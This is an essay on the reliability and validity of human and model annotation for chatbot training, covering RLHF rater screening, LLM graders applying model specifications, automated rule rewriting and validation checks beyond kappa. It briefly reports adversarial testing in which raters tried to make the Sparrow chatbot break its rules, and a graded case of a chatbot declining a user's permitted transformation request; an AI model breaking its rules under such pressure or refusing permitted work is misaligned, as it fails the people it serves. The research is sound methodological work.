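Companies that build chatbots also pay people to judge what is offensive, harmful or acceptable, and use the judgements to change how the chatbots behave. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare several answers to the same request. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer the raters would prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well with it. If the raters share a misconception, the chatbot may repeat it to everyone who uses it, whereas a misconception shared by the annotators of a Twitter dataset will make some research papers wrong.

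### How early projects chose their raters

Several projects from 2019 to 2023 published how they picked their raters. They are history now, and companies may work differently today.

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers sent a labelling company instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. The researchers and the company's labellers picked the same answer 38 per cent of the time on a sentiment task and 46 per cent of the time on summaries, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers warn against testing a model with the same people whose labels trained it, because success then means that the model has fitted their judgements but "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about".

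In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), another OpenAI project, labellers chose between two summaries and agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time. The team judged the labellers' quality by how often they agreed with the researchers, which was about 73 per cent of the time. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised that agreement from 72 to 77 per cent.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Labellers therefore agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the project had no firmer standard for judging the labellers' work.

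Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The researchers and candidates labelled the same texts for sensitive content and ranked the same model answers. The researchers looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time, but did not apply this cutoff strictly. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests and named the cultural groups whose sensitivities they felt able to recognise.

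The screened contractors later agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, while a second group from the same hiring firms, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. If each comparison is a choice between two answers and guessing gives 50 per cent agreement, these figures correspond to kappas of about .45 and .55. There is no sign that screening raised agreement here, though it can have a large effect when the rejected applicants share a minority view.

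The 72.6 per cent agreement rate is also a poor measure of agreement on moral questions, because only about 7 per cent of the requests in the training comparisons involved sensitive content and about 1 per cent asked for a moral judgement. It shows that paid raters with the same instructions rank poems, summaries and brainstorming lists more alike than chance would predict, but raters who never agreed about offensive content could produce the same rate.

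The instructions affected the labels too. During training, the contractors had to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same rater could therefore prefer an answer that fully complied with a dangerous request under the training instructions but not under the evaluation instructions.

Meta screened its annotators more strictly for *Llama 2* (2023). They had to match the company's criteria on 80 per cent of the answers in one test and share the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions in another. Two people who each match the team on at least 27 questions must match each other on at least 23, or about three-quarters. The screening therefore guaranteed some agreement before labelling began, at least on questions like those in the test.

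The Llama 2 team also left comparisons out of the safety data when a rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because the team believed that people would prefer safer answers. This may well be sensible for training a chatbot, but nobody could use the remaining data to find out whether people do prefer safer answers, or how often the raters disagreed with Meta about it.

DeepMind tried to narrow each judgement its raters made. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, described Sparrow, a chatbot that supported its answers with web searches. They thought broad words such as "toxicity" were ambiguous, so they wrote 23 short rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening", and asked raters about each rule separately. Moral annotation projects do something similar when they ask a yes/no question about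 each moral foundation.

Raters for the chatbot Sparrow completed a tutorial and comprehension checks but did not always agree on whether it had broken a rule. Glaese and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous requirements and partly to raters who lacked the knowledge to check a claim. They report that Sparrow broke a rule in 8 per cent of the conversations in which a rater tried to make it do so. The same rater judged whether the attempt had succeeded, so this figure depends on how strictly each rater read the rule.

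### Model specifications as codebooks

By 2025, developers were increasingly training chatbots on long written policies, which they call model specifications or constitutions. These documents serve as codebooks, and the annotator applying them is often another language model. In constitutional AI, for example, a model reads a principle and picks which of two answers follows it better, and developers use these choices in training.

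Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how consistently models apply a written specification. They chose OpenAI's because it was the only detailed one publicly available. They wrote requests that forced a trade-off between two values, such as following instructions and protecting a business, and collected answers from five OpenAI models. They then had three other models, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the whole specification and grade each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

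Over 5,000 answers, the graders reached a Fleiss' kappa of .42. Claude flagged 48.1 per cent of the answers as a problem, o3 35.5 per cent and Gemini 36.5 per cent. Claude and o3 gave the same verdict on 67.5 per cent of the answers, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8 per cent. These rates give a kappa of about .34 for the first pair and .50 for the second. The requests were designed to be difficult, so graders would probably agree more on ordinary ones. Newer models might also agree more, but they would still have to guess wherever the text leaves a question open.

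Zhang and colleagues read the conflicting verdicts and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. The o3 grader passed the answer because nothing in it was false. The Claude grader failed it because leaving out well-established theories conflicts with the specification's requirement of factual accuracy.

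In another case, a user asked a chatbot to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and it declined. Gemini gave the refusal a passing grade, citing a passage that allows polite pushback. Claude gave it a failing grade, citing an exception that lets users have their own material transformed.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using such splits to find where a specification needs a clearer definition or another example. This is good advice when the writers knew what they meant but expressed it badly. The homeschool case may be different. OpenAI could get the graders to agree by adding either "users may ask for any topic to be left out" or "say so when a curriculum omits established science", but choosing between them means deciding how far a chatbot should defer to parents.

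The results also depended heavily on how the team combined the graders' verdicts. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five models failed 9.7 per cent of the time if a majority of graders had to flag an answer, and 49.4 per cent if one grader was enough. A company could use either method to report its "compliance rate".

Graders can agree unanimously and still miss differences in how useful answers are. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The graders marked every answer as compliant, although the answers with advice were clearly more useful.

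### Rewriting a rule until the judges agree

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, drew on law to find ways to reduce this kind of disagreement. They adapted 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, and had five openly available models judge whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85 per cent.

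Courts interpret unclear statutes using conventions known as canons. A court may, for instance, stick to the ordinary meaning of the words or prefer the reading that best serves the law's purpose. He and colleagues turned twelve such approaches into instructions for AI models. Telling all five model judges to read a rule the same way usually reduced their disagreement, though for the rule about humanity's benefit only one of the twelve instructions clearly helped. Without any instruction, the models tended to read rules broadly, so omitting the instruction did not make them neutral.

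Legislatures and government agencies can also rewrite an unclear rule, and He and colleagues automated this. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all judges give the same yes/no answer and 1 when they split evenly. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each wording twelve times, once with each legal approach. The process favoured wordings that produced less disagreement, and one version also penalised wordings that differed greatly from the original text. The team applied this process to the five rules with the most disagreement and tested the results on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

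| Original rule: the response must… | Selected rewrite: the response must… | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | .27 | .03 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | .35 | .10 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that "violates" it | .32 | .05 |
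| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | .41 | .03 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | .34 | .02 |

The first three rewrites turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe and gets one. Under the old wording, a literal reader could say that the recipe does not "discourage and oppose" torture, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would say that the rule doesn't apply. Under the new wording, both would say that the recipe complies. That is an improvement if the rule was meant only to prevent endorsements of torture. If it was also meant to make the chatbot object when a user praises torture, a bland reply to that user now passes when it should fail. He and colleagues acknowledge that this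 rule's meaning shifted, although their discussion gives the old and new versions in the opposite order from their list.

Entropy, like raw agreement, looks good when nearly every answer satisfies a rule or nearly every answer breaks it. To tell whether a better score came from a clearer rule, a team would need to compare the share of answers that comply before and after the rewrite.

The problem was worse in a less constrained version of the method, which turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a rule that required "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges will seldom disagree about whether an answer contains a song or rhyme, but that doesn't show whether it minimizes long-term risks. Seven people checked whether the rewrites had kept the meaning of the originals. The rules from this version failed, while the rewrites in the table passed,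 including the one that replaced opposing torture with not promoting it.

The procedure is a calibration round without people. He and colleagues improved on many human projects by testing the final wording on new material. But an annotator in a calibration meeting can point out something the others missed or object that a proposed rule is unfair. The program that rewrote the rules received example conversations and disagreement scores, but no objections. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee that a rewritten rule matches its author's intent, and that reasonable people sometimes want a rule to stay open.

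### When the annotators are language models

The twelve "interpreters" in the rewriting experiment were a single model given twelve different instructions. If that model is wrong about what threatens humanity, so are all twelve interpreters. Their agreement shows that the new wording is interpreted consistently under different instructions, but it is even weaker evidence of a sound moral label than agreement among trained people. This is because the interpreters share all their training, while human annotators share a codebook and some meetings.

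Models from the same company are also alike. Zhang and colleagues compared which values twelve models favoured when answering difficult requests, and for most values the models grouped by company. For example, the Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, while the OpenAI models and xAI's Grok put more on efficiency. Agreement among five Claude models on an ethical question is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent raters. Agreement among models from different companies is better evidence, and the kappa of .42 among the three graders shows that such models can disagree. But they presumably learned from much of the same public text, so they are likely to share some errors.

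*BabelSafe* (2026), a safety test in several languages, based its labels on agreement among AI models applying written rules. Five models from five companies read each item with the relevant safety rule and decided whether the item broke it. The team kept only the items on which at least four models agreed. Two other models later checked how well repeated attempts to extract the rules reproduced the original ones, and found almost perfect consistency. Both were newer models from the Claude and Qwen families, which had also supplied two of the five annotators.

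The strength of evidence from a four-out-of-five rule depends on whether the models' errors are independent. Suppose the written rules give a correct answer for every item and each model is right 80 per cent of the time. The models' errors could all be independent, or all five models could make the same mistake on 15 per cent of the items and err independently on the rest.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
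|---|---|---|
| Each model's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Items with at least four in agreement | 74% | 97% |
| Correct labels among those items | 99% | 85% |

The models with shared errors agree on nearly everything, so they look much better, but their labels are worse. Discarding the contested items also makes software look better than it is, a problem Oschatz and colleagues found in their simulation.

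Comparing a model's labels with people's helps only if the people have some independence from the model. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 answers that GPT-4o had also judged. Their guidelines mirrored GPT-4o's instructions, with the same kind of definitions and examples. Average kappa between the model and the annotators was .64, which is good evidence that GPT-4o follows these instructions much as people do. This agreement can't show whether the definition of "unsafe" is a good one, because the model and the annotators were both given it. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", raised kappa to .67. *IndicSafe* interprets this as a sign that many of the disagreements are borderline cases, but such a small rise suggests that most are not.

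A model can also affect human labels without producing any. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people recruited online judged whether an AI assistant's action leaked sensitive information and explained their answers. A language model scored how specific each explanation was. The team reviewed people with many low scores and removed all labels from those it confirmed as poor annotators. This seems fairer than screening by agreement, since a person with an unusual view can still explain it well, but it might disadvantage people who write briefly. The team also dropped labels that annotators had marked "unsure", which were a record of real doubt. After giving their first answers, annotators saw an AI-written comparison of the two actions. If any revised their labels after reading it, part of their agreement came from the model.

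*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more demanding comparison, which replaces one human annotator at a time with a language model and checks whether the group's Krippendorff's alpha stays about the same. Alpha stayed about the same for film ratings. For the truthfulness of political claims, the study could not show that the groups were equivalent, which is a weaker result than showing that they differed. The method can establish that a model is about as consistent with the group as its human members are. But in a group with an alpha near zero, someone answering at random could also pass, so teams should be wary of using it for the rarest moral labels.

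### What developers can say about their labels

A developer could reply that its raters only had to apply the company's policy consistently, not discover what harm is, so agreement with the people who wrote the policy is the right target. On this view, Meta's tests were ordinary job training, and a language model that applies the policy more consistently than a tired contractor is an improvement. Low agreement is a defect here, because a company whose graders reach a kappa of .42 can't claim to be applying one policy to difficult cases.

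This reply is sound for prescriptive annotation. It supports reports of policy violations, such as Glaese and colleagues' report of how often Sparrow broke their rules, but it doesn't support claims to have measured harm or aligned a chatbot with human values.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned InstructGPT with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than with any broader notion of human values. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, about half identified as Southeast Asian and three-quarters were under 35. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the labels also reflect the researchers' preferences.

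Ouyang and colleagues also had trouble measuring harm. They first asked labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the answer. They point out that a toxic answer could do damage in a public chatbot but be useful to a team building a toxicity filter. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. Raters can agree on these more easily because they only need to read the text.

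A developer needs some evidence about the effects on people, as well as consistent raters, to claim that 2 per cent of test conversations were harmful and not just against the company's policy.

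## Checks that go beyond a trained-rater kappa

To show more than consistency, a team has to collect labels that its annotators' shared training did not determine. It can collect them from the same annotators at a later date, from people who have the codebook but no training, or from people who have never seen the codebook.

### Relabelling by the same annotator

The simplest check is to have annotators label some posts a second time, without seeing their first answers and after enough time to forget them. If they often contradict themselves, many of the labels are slips or guesses, and the team shouldn't present the differences between annotators as differences in outlook. If they repeat their answers but still disagree with each other, they probably hold different settled views.

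*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found the second pattern. Annotators rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, and their agreement with each other was poor (alpha = .33 for similarity of meaning). When they saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. One point is a lenient margin on a five-point scale, but guessing would have produced larger changes.

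Annotators' views are not always settled. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had online workers label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The 16 people who finished gave the same answer 74 per cent of the time. When judging whether a text was offensive, they also matched their own earlier answers 74 per cent of the time, and each other's answers 68 per cent.

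Suppose each worker had a settled view of every text but recorded the opposite by accident 15 per cent of the time. Workers would then match their own earlier answers about 74 per cent of the time, and two workers with identical views would match each other equally often. Agreement between workers would fall to 68 per cent if their settled views differed on only about one text in eight. This model is crude, since some people may have changed their minds, but it suggests that inconsistency could account for most of the disagreement, even though the researchers had chosen texts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

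Few teams would notice this, because few ask annotators to label the same items again. One person whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed about annotation asked, "Like, check over your own work?" Abercrombie's team found 56 papers that reported such a check among more than 80,000. Over half of the 56 concern machine translation, and only one is about abusive language. Fifteen don't give enough information to work out the delay between the two rounds of labeling, and most of the others repeated the items in the same session, when annotators may remember their answers.

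Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that combining the two kinds of agreement would also separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. Annotators should disagree with each other but not with themselves on a subjective item, and with both on an ambiguous one. Two researchers tested this by sorting the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories were not significantly related to the agreement figures. The researchers' own kappas ranged from .02 to .47, so the test may have failed because the sorting was poor. Either way, a team can't yet use relabelling to determine why annotators disagree about a particular post.

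The choice of texts to rescore also matters. When two of Gailit and colleagues' Estonian annotators rescored texts after four months, their new scores correlated with their own old ones at .58 and .42, lower than the .68 correlation between the two annotators. These texts were chosen mainly for disagreement, so the sample probably contained an unusual number of slips, and a random sample would be a fairer test.

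In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, explained each label, and later checked their own explanations and other people's. Agreement (alpha) was .35 at first. It rose to .50 without the labels that annotators rejected when reviewing their own work, and to .69 when their peers' rejections counted too. The first rise is good evidence that some of the original labels were slips. The second may also come from removing unusual readings that the majority outvoted.

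Having annotators label the same posts again later cannot expose a bad rule. An annotator who has learned to mark fairness whenever a post mentions rights will mark it for a post about a novelist's film rights in March and again in May.

### People who have only the codebook

Annotators may not follow a project's written rules exactly, because they also rely on what was said in meetings. To check, the team can recruit new annotators, give them only the codebook, and have them label a random sample that the team has already labelled. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, call a labelling process reproducible if different annotators can deliver the same results from the same documentation.

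The team should compare the newcomers with each other and with its own annotators. If the newcomers disagree among themselves, the codebook is unclear. If they agree with each other but not with the team, the team has probably come to interpret the codebook differently from how it reads to others, and later users who read it will misunderstand the labels. Bolognesi's novices did almost as well as the trained group, so a codebook can convey nearly everything annotators need to know.

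An outsider can also test whether the material itself is understandable. Conry-Murray and colleagues describe a project that removed identifying details from interviews with survivors of sexual assault. The team then had a coder who had not taken part in the interviews interpret the transcripts, to see whether the survivors' meaning had come through.

A team can address the same problem, which Hopp and Weber raised in their dispute with Wang and Liu, by keeping the people who wrote the codebook out of the reliability sample. If those people do label the sample, the team should report agreement separately among them, among the other annotators, and between the two groups.

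Even careful methodologists don't always do this. Two members of Conry-Murray's team drafted the coding scheme for their review of psychology articles, then coded a random fifth of the articles to test agreement. Their kappas ranged from .86 to 1. Most of the questions were factual, such as whether an article supplied a coding manual, so any understandings the two shared but hadn't written down probably mattered little. Whether a manual had enough detail is more a matter of judgement, and the kappa of 1 on that question presumably comes from about 14 manuals, a fifth of the 72 they found.

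A bad rule passes all of these tests if it is clearly written. Newcomers would find the film rights in the codebook's definition as reliably as the team did.

### People who have not seen the codebook

To catch a bad rule, the team needs judgements that the codebook hasn't influenced. It can get some by having its own annotators label a sample before training. After training, they label the same posts again, and the team looks for reversals. Suppose one annotator in ten marked "The council never answers its phone" as a complaint about fairness before training, and nine in ten do so afterwards. A drop in careless errors can't explain that change, since hardly anyone saw fairness in the post at first. Either the annotators learned to notice something they had missed, or the codebook led them to label something as fairness that isn't. The team has to read the post and the rule together to decide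 which.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. Its 25 annotators, who included psychologists, teachers, parents and teenagers, looked for 20 techniques of social influence in AI-generated dialogues. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. Between rounds, the team held a session to answer questions but used no dialogue as an example, to avoid steering particular judgements. Other teams could copy this sensible precaution.

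Agreement between annotators barely changed, from an alpha of .319 to .327, while their confidence rose significantly. The annotators kept only about 65 per cent of their technique labels. Use of the label "liking" fell by a quarter, while use of "labeling", another technique, rose by nearly half. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the annotators had learned to tell overlapping techniques apart. The annotators may instead have drifted towards categories that were easier to spot, and the labels provide no evidence for one explanation over the other.

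The team also gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and tested its predictions on the main set. It did slightly better with second-round labels than with first-round ones, scoring .536 against .521, where 1 is a perfect match. But the same annotators had labelled the main set, so the gain may only reflect that their habits had settled. The study also can't show what training changed, because every annotator had a session on social influence and its definitions before the first round.

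Untrained readers who never join the project can provide a better standard of comparison than a few annotators' early answers. The team gives them the posts and a plain question, averages their answers, and correlates the average with the trained labels. In the earlier illustration of how validity can fall, the narrow rule and the good rule both gave a reliability of .80. The average of ten untrained readers would correlate at about .49 with an annotator trained on the narrow rule and at about .74 with one trained on the good rule, so this check could distinguish two codebooks that kappa cannot tell apart. A low correlation is evidence against the labels, especially if the differences cluster around one rule.

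Ross's experiment was in effect a small version of this check. Readers with and without Twitter's definition ranked the tweets in much the same way. Röttger's experiment also has the groups needed for this check.

### Two codebooks for one construct

The most demanding check requires a second codebook. Two teams separately write guidelines for fairness, train their own annotators and label the same 1,000 posts. One codebook might concentrate on unequal shares and the other on people who jump queues or cheat in exams. Each team could reach a reliability of 0.85 while the labels of two annotators from different teams correlate at only 0.40.

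Some of the gap is noise, because two imperfect measures can't correlate perfectly even if they measure the same thing. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which here is 0.85:

corrected correlation = 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.47

The two sets of labels share about 22 per cent of their reliable variance (0.47 squared), so most of what each team measures consistently is something the other team doesn't measure.

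If each annotator marks 200 of the 1,000 posts as fairness, two annotators from the same team will have about 176 of those posts in common, and two from different teams about 104. A researcher studying who talks about fairness could easily get different answers from the two datasets. Neither team's kappa could have shown this, since each measures agreement only among people who learned the same codebook.

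The correlation also limits how valid the labels can be. If the two codebooks have nothing in common apart from fairness itself, the correlation between the teams is the product of their validities. At least one team must then have a validity of .63 or lower, although a reliability of .85 would allow up to .92. The check doesn't show which team that is, because one could be at .92 and the other at .43, or both could be at .63.

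A high correlation would be encouraging but not conclusive, because two teams can share a misconception. The codebooks also have to be independent, so comparing moral foundations corpora that adapted the same codebook isn't enough. The Reddit corpus comes closest to providing this check because it redefined its categories, though it wasn't designed for that purpose. A model trained on its labels was poor at finding fairness in the Twitter corpus, but that result is hard to interpret because the platforms differ.

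Measurement theorists call this kind of evidence convergent validity, and Harvey and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to assess with existing datasets. They cite a review of text collections labelled for negation, in which a third had no annotation guidelines and the rest had incomplete or inconsistent guidelines. Without guidelines, a low correlation between two datasets could come from different definitions or from poor work. The teams would need to plan the comparison before they begin.

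### Recording which rule an annotator applied

The checks so far compare labels, but two annotators can reach the same label for different reasons. Ruggeri and colleagues propose a guideline-centred method in which annotators never see the labels. They read a text and choose the guidelines that apply to it, and the researchers then convert those choices into labels.

The team tried this on the subjectivity task described earlier. One pair of annotators labelled two batches of 100 sentences in the usual way, with alphas of .54 and .62. A second pair chose from the twelve guidelines instead, and their alphas were .46 and .58 on the resulting labels but only .29 and .39 on the guidelines themselves. They chose different guidelines for 115 of the 200 sentences, but 66 of those still got the same label, so the labels matched on 151. In discussion, they settled 25 of the 115 cases on guidelines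 that neither had originally chosen.

Software can also label a comment correctly for the wrong reason. Ruggeri's team trained a model to match social media comments with eleven kinds of sexism. By their published error counts, it flagged 788 of 970 sexist comments as sexist but assigned 423 of those to the wrong kind.

Recording the reason for each label helps validity mainly because later users can undo a rule they reject. If a fairness dataset records that one post qualified because it mentions rights and another because it objects to an unequal share, a critic who rejects the rule about rights can remove the labels based on it without relabelling the data.

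Jikeli and colleagues (2023) also had annotators record the guideline that applied when they labelled posts for antisemitism, but according to Ruggeri and colleagues, the annotators recorded the label too. Ruggeri's team objects that an annotator could pick the label first and then find a guideline to justify it, as Lumley's essay raters seem to have done. Hiding the labels makes this harder, but an annotator who sees a guideline about sarcasm can probably guess that it leads to "subjective".

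Neither design tests whether the guidelines describe the concept. Four annotators are too few to estimate how much the method reduces agreement, and the method has not yet been tested on labels such as purity, where annotators may struggle to give any reason.

Rair and colleagues (April 2026) test the criteria before anyone commits to final labels. Several annotators answer every criterion yes or no for every sentence, and the researchers then look for criteria on which the annotators disagree and pairs of criteria that tend to occur together. They count only sentences where at least one annotator said yes. Otherwise a rare criterion would look stable because annotators agree on the many sentences where it is absent, the same effect that inflates PABAK.

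One study applied its nine criteria for commercial documents to 4,699 sentences, with five language models as annotators. "Perceived quality" was fairly clear. Of the sentences that at least one model marked as meeting it, all five did so in 45 per cent. "Mandatory requirement" was not clear, with the models unanimous in 20 per cent of cases and split three to two in 38 per cent, perhaps because the wording didn't settle whether "mandatory" meant by law, by contract or in practice. A vague criterion in a moral codebook, such as "disrespects tradition", might fail in the same way. This method would identify the criterion, whereas a low overall kappa would not.

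Five human experts then labelled a subset without using the nine criteria. They split most often between performance and user experience, the two categories that the models had separated least well. This happened on 37.5 per cent of the relevant sentences, compared with 15 to 17 per cent for the other pairs, which is decent evidence that the overlap was not peculiar to the models. But because the experts didn't use the criteria, we don't know whether people would find the same ones unclear. The method also can't detect a criterion that is clear but wrong, because all the annotators would apply it the same way.

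### Cost, misunderstanding and policy labels

These checks cost money. Suppose a project has three annotators label each of 10,000 posts, for 30,000 labels in total, and runs every check on a random 300.

| Check | Extra labels | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators relabel later | 900 | Slips and unsettled judgements |
| Three newcomers with only the codebook | 900 | Rules that the team never wrote down |
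| Three annotators label before training | 900 | Judgements that the codebook reversed |
| Ten untrained readers | 3,000 | A written rule that departs from ordinary reading |
| Three annotators with a second codebook | 900 | A rule peculiar to one team |

The total is 6,600 labels, 22 per cent more than the project already needs, and someone also has to write and teach the second codebook. Recording guidelines takes even longer. In Ruggeri's study it took about 150 minutes per batch instead of 60, so a large project might do it only for the sample. Klie and colleagues accept that a limited budget forces a compromise between checking and labelling. But skipping 300 checks seems unwise if it leaves 10,000 posts with labels that mean something other than the project intended.

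Repetition can also lower quality. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Krippendorff's warning that retesting encourages carelessness and lets tired annotators relax their standards. Spreading the repeated posts through ordinary batches should help, and it also stops annotators from preparing for a test.

A stronger objection is that untrained readers may misunderstand the concept. For example, a reader who takes purity to mean only sexual morality will miss disgust at a polluted river. If untrained readers share enough of this misunderstanding, even the good rule might correlate with their average at only about .59, not far above the .49 for a narrow rule compared with better readers. A low correlation is therefore a reason to read the disputed posts, but it does not by itself show that the rule is bad. The team can also avoid the technical word and ask whether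 the writer treats something as sacred or disgusting, though that question already gives readers some of the guidance a codebook would.

Some checks do not apply to a label that records only a breach of a platform's policy. Disagreement with untrained readers or with another company's codebook is not a fault in such a label, because companies may forbid different things. The checks that use relabelling and newcomers still matter, because people who did not write the policy must be able to apply it. The other checks become necessary when the company calls the same labels "harm".

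### What to report beside kappa

Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. They judged that most of the papers they assessed managed quality well, but that about 30 per cent did so poorly. Papers often reported an agreement figure without interpreting it, and used samples too small to support it. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting confidence intervals and analysing where annotators disagreed. In the earlier example of 100 posts labelled for fairness, the kappa of 0.52 has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from roughly 0.34 to 0.71.

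A paper that presents moral labels should give:

- the full codebook, including default rules and any changes made during the project, with the date of each change;
- kappa for each label with its interval, the share of posts that received the label, and the number of tests the team ran before it passed;
- who labelled the reliability sample, whether any of them wrote the codebook, and whether they had discussed those posts;
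- how many applicants failed the qualification test, how many posts the team dropped, and why;
- each annotator's labels from before any discussion, as well as the final ones;
- the result of at least one comparison with people who had not learned the codebook, if the paper names the labels after a concept and not after its criteria.

Most of these cost nothing except space in an appendix. For a dataset on fairness, with invented figures, the core of the report could be as short as this:

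"Two annotators who did not write the codebook reached a kappa of .78 (95 per cent interval .69 to .87) on 300 new posts at the first attempt, and each marked 22 per cent as fairness. Two newcomers who had only the codebook agreed with them at .70. The labels correlated at .52 with the average of ten untrained readers. Most of the differences were on posts about legal rights, which our codebook counts as fairness but the readers usually did not."
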